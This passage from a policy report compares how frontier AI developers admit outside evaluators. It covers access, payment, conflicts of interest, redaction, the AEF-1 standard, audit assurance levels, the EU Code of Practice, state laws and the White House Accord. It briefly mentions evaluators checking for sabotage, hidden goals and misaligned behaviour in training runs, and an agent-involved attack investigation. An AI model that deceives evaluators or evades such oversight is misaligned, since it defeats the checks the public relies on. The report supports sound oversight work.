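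| Who controls publication? | METR publishes without a veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports; OpenAI can seek redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic gives outside evaluators more access than OpenAI does. OpenAI's assessors have published unusually specific terms, so readers can later check whether the company honoured them. Disclosure remains a problem at both companies. Anthropic gave METR rich evidence but then redacted most of the best material. OpenAI has already ruled out publication of some of Transluce's findings, although the work has not yet begun.

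METR is currently measuring research speed at Anthropic and looking for misaligned behaviour in a training run at OpenAI, so its results won't show which company is safer. Working inside both companies could eventually make it easier for METR to compare their safety practices.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large developers have taken steps to involve outsiders without embedding them in the company. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, which includes external audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Signing the accord does not commit a company to embedding anyone, because an auditor can do that work by reviewing documents for a few weeks.

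Google and Meta also shared internal information with METR for its study in early 2026. METR now also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, although Amazon was not one of the four companies in its May report. These pilots covered some of the same questions as embedding evaluators, but METR depended more on what each company chose to send.

Microsoft and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, have had pre-release testing agreements with CAISI since May, but the published terms include nothing about letting government testers watch training or question employees. Musk's support for Amodei's proposal suggests that SpaceX might be willing to go further, though supporting a plan is much easier for a company than opening its records.

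## Conditions for independence, and what rules require

Evaluators who work inside Anthropic or OpenAI rely on the company for nearly everything they use, including the models, the records and usually the computers, so they need more than honesty to reach and publish their own conclusions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and have the funding and agreements to continue their work. By that definition, few outside tests of unreleased models have been fully independent, because the evaluator usually can't repeat them on the same version once the company ends its access.

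### What can compromise an evaluator

Payment is the most obvious risk to independence. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees may soften a report to win the next contract, even if no fee is tied to the result. METR avoids this by relying on donations, and it refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It also receives money from UK AISI and has a contract to advise the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under EU law. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments, accepts nothing from others, and reports which arrangement applied.

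METR does accept free tokens from the companies. A developer can stop supplying tokens at any time, whereas a foundation can't easily take back a grant because one developer disliked a report. Adan and colleagues likewise count grants as resources the evaluator controls, and a provider's credits as only partly under its control. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it had partial independence at most. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one of the joint exercises, but no document shows that it ran a model.

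None of those cases was a pre-release test of a frontier model, so we can't infer from the study how much free tokens influence METR. Paying for the tokens would also solve only part of the problem, because METR can buy access to public models but not to unreleased ones. The need to be invited back therefore probably puts more pressure on METR than the free tokens do, and METR has acknowledged feeling that pressure.

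An evaluator's other business with the developer is a separate problem. Accenture, for example, is both Anthropic's evaluator and its commercial partner. Even if its evaluation staff never speak to its sales staff, a report that frightened customers away from Claude would hurt both companies. Large firms do have an advantage over a small nonprofit, because losing a single client won't close them.

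Critics have also objected to the evaluators' social ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, Axios, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top companies. Critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organization from which METR grew and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

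AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier lab are well suited to judging its models. That is true and will remain so for some years. The critics combine two complaints that imply opposite biases. An evaluator who shares the movement's fears might exaggerate a danger, while one whose friends work at the company might play it down. METR's published reviews don't consistently do either. METR has agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low, and has also found one of the company's arguments inadequate.

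*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. This would address conflicts of interest that arise from job changes, but not those that arise from marriages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with the people they are assessing, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

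The last risk is that companies control publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 are stricter than its description of them. They classify both the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. Under a clause like that, anything OpenAI told an evaluator about GPT-5 in July 2025 would still be confidential today, even though OpenAI has released several models since.

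### The companies' case for redaction

OpenAI argues that it can share non-public information only under non-disclosure agreements. Without them, companies would probably tell evaluators less. Some details could also help attackers or rivals, as Anthropic has argued.

Evaluators accept a good deal of confidentiality. METR restricts information about unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved. SecureBio withholds biological details that someone could misuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* also accepts that many relevant facts are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It notes that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and to the security firms they hire to break into their systems. On this view, the public needs a trustworthy expert's conclusion more than it needs the raw evidence.

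Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, disagrees. She thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competing companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough for anyone to copy a method and see whether it works. Outside scientists also need the evidence to contribute much to safety standards. They have less to gain than company employees from going faster, so they might strike a different balance between speed and safety. Publishing the evidence also lets other people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

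Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that evaluators lack the staff to publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could. That seems generous, since OpenAI had kept most of the quotes from agents' reasoning out of the public version.

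Evaluators may also be unable to settle a question even with access, as METR found in its study of research speed at Anthropic. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the new arrangements produce useful results. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

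Almost no one wants to publish instructions for an attack, so the disagreement is mainly about commercial secrets. Cotra has the better argument when an evaluator's conclusion depends on such a secret, as METR's did at Anthropic, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust an evaluator the company chose.

### AEF-1 and the letter of September 18

The evaluators' main attempt to set the terms of evaluations in advance is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists it in its references as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", version 1, dated December 4, 2025. People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio helped write it, so evaluators set the standard for their own work.

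AEF-1 sets conditions for individual evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators need at least to be able to query the model freely, and ideally to have access to its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

SecureBio has explained how it applies the standard in practice:

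- It asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training.
- It reports which versions it had and for how long, and states publicly if its access was inadequate.
- Developers see its report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable.
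- If it redacts something, it indicates whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on the private and shared tasks, because a model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't work out which tasks to train for. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate.

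An evaluator can meet these conditions only if its contract allows it to. SecureBio's rule on unfavourable results is hard to reconcile with a contract that requires OpenAI's written approval for anything the evaluator publishes, unless OpenAI agrees not to withhold approval. Evaluators can cite the standard in negotiations and as a reason to turn down a bad offer, but they can't use it to force a company to accept the conditions.

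The September pledges to embed evaluators prompted the forum to publish a broader list. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce, SecureBio and FAR.AI, all in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

1. **Independence.** AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses possible conflicts of interest.
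2. **Different viewpoints.** Companies should embed several organizations with expertise in different risks, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. Redaction should be time-limited, and only for intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
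4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from lawsuits over unflattering conclusions, and funding that will survive them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one.

Neither company's current arrangements meet all the conditions. Accenture appears to fail the first because of its other business with Anthropic, a partnership Anthropic announced on the day the letter came out. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth condition, while OpenAI's rules on talking to employees fall well short of it.

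The third condition has a large gap because it allows redaction for intellectual property, which would cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's study of the company's research speed. The time limit might help, but the letter doesn't specify its length or whether it applies to how long the company has to make redactions or how long they last. Having commercial redactions expire after about a year would be worthwhile, since secrets about training methods lose value as the field advances.

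Many of the signatories work for organizations that would gain access or contracts if companies accepted the letter, which is a reason to read it as a negotiating position. Their interest is a weak argument against the conditions themselves, because most of them would also bind the evaluators.

### How auditing differs from testing

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, gives outside assessments a modest role. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes them as a complement to a company's own assessments, to be used "where appropriate", and says they can confirm claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, who runs an institute that promotes such audits, calls for a much larger role.

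An audit covers a company's practices as well as its models, and compares them with the company's own promises, the law and good practice in the industry. Suppose a company promises never to sell a model with dangerous biological skills unless a filter is running. A tester would try to get harmful answers past the filter. An auditor would also want to know whether the filter was on for every customer last month, who could turn it off, and whether anyone recorded doing so.

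Auditors would need to interview staff and see records of decisions and figures on how the company uses its computing power. The paper recommends that they disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors' conclusions would state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a new release or a serious incident.

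The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence evaluators' conclusions deserve. They are different from the Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, AL1 to AL3, which describe what access evaluators receive.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best practice of early 2026; a baseline for frontier AI generally |
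| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and wider coverage of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic since then looks like a move towards AAL-2, because it covers the whole company and draws on a lot of secret material. But METR still relied on Anthropic for the unreleased models' scores, and AAL-2 is supposed to reduce that kind of reliance.

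Cotra objects that auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of a model are mostly too vague to check. She wants outsiders to spend their time producing new evidence instead. Brundage and his co-authors agree that audits need meaningful standards to check against. An audit could work now for a promise like the one about the biology filter. But Cotra is right about claims that a model has no hidden goals, where an audit certificate might give false reassurance.

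### The EU Code of Practice

European law comes closest to requiring outside tests of particular models before release. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, but the Act's preamble allows that testing to be internal or external. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways.

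Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign. Under the Act, the European Commission could begin fining developers of these models on August 2, 2026.

Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. There are two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early on, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

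Both exceptions make sense on their own. Testing every minor update would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a company can't hire qualified evaluators if none are available. But the company makes the first judgement about whether its new model is similar enough and whether an applicant is qualified. The AI Office can challenge those judgements, although by then the model may be on sale.

Of the rules, the Code is the most specific about evaluators' work itself. Besides the 20-business-day yardstick, it says adequate access can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. After releasing a model, they should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access for research and not retaliate against them for good-faith testing and publication.

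The Code is weaker on disclosure. The full report on a model goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. It also lets the company choose the evaluator and doesn't settle who pays for pre-release tests.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

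A company could comply with SB 53 by reporting that no outsider took part. The law therefore leaves all seven comparison questions to the company, though it makes silence about outside testing harder to justify. Its redaction rule is useful. A developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators had to negotiate for something similar.

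SB 53 also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries aren't made public, and the law doesn't require an outsider to check them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California allows 15 days for most incidents. Faster reports may give evaluators more to investigate, but the Act doesn't require companies to grant them access, so it also leaves the seven questions unanswered.

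Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

A yearly audit is better suited to matters that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, than to individual models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months in 2026, and an auditor who came once a year could arrive after all three had been released. The value of the audits will depend on how much the auditor can see, who pays, and how much of the result is made public, none of which is determined by an annual schedule.

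### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

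The Accord may still change practice sooner than any state law. It covers Meta, which declined to sign the EU Code, and SpaceX, whose xAI division has disclosed little about its outside testers. Companies that want the administration's goodwill also have reasons to keep a promise to the president. OpenAI, for example, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they will choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors have to check. A company that hires an auditor also normally selects and pays it, which is the arrangement most likely to produce a lenient auditor. Because the promise is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

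The table applies the seven comparison questions to each set of rules. A dash means the requirements described above do not settle the question.

| Question | EU Code | California and New York | Illinois | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the developer admit? | Qualified evaluators that it appoints | — | An independent auditor | An outside auditor that it hires |
| When does the work start? | Before release, with research access afterwards | — | Yearly audits from 2028 | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |
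| How long does it last? | 20 business days as an example for most evaluations | — | — | — |
| Which version of the model? | Can include one with the fewest safeguards | — | — | — |
| What non-public information? | Whatever is adequate for the evaluation | — | — | — |
| Who pays? | Access after release is free; otherwise — | — | — | — |
| Who controls publication? | Full report to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | California: the developer discloses how far outsiders took part | — | — |
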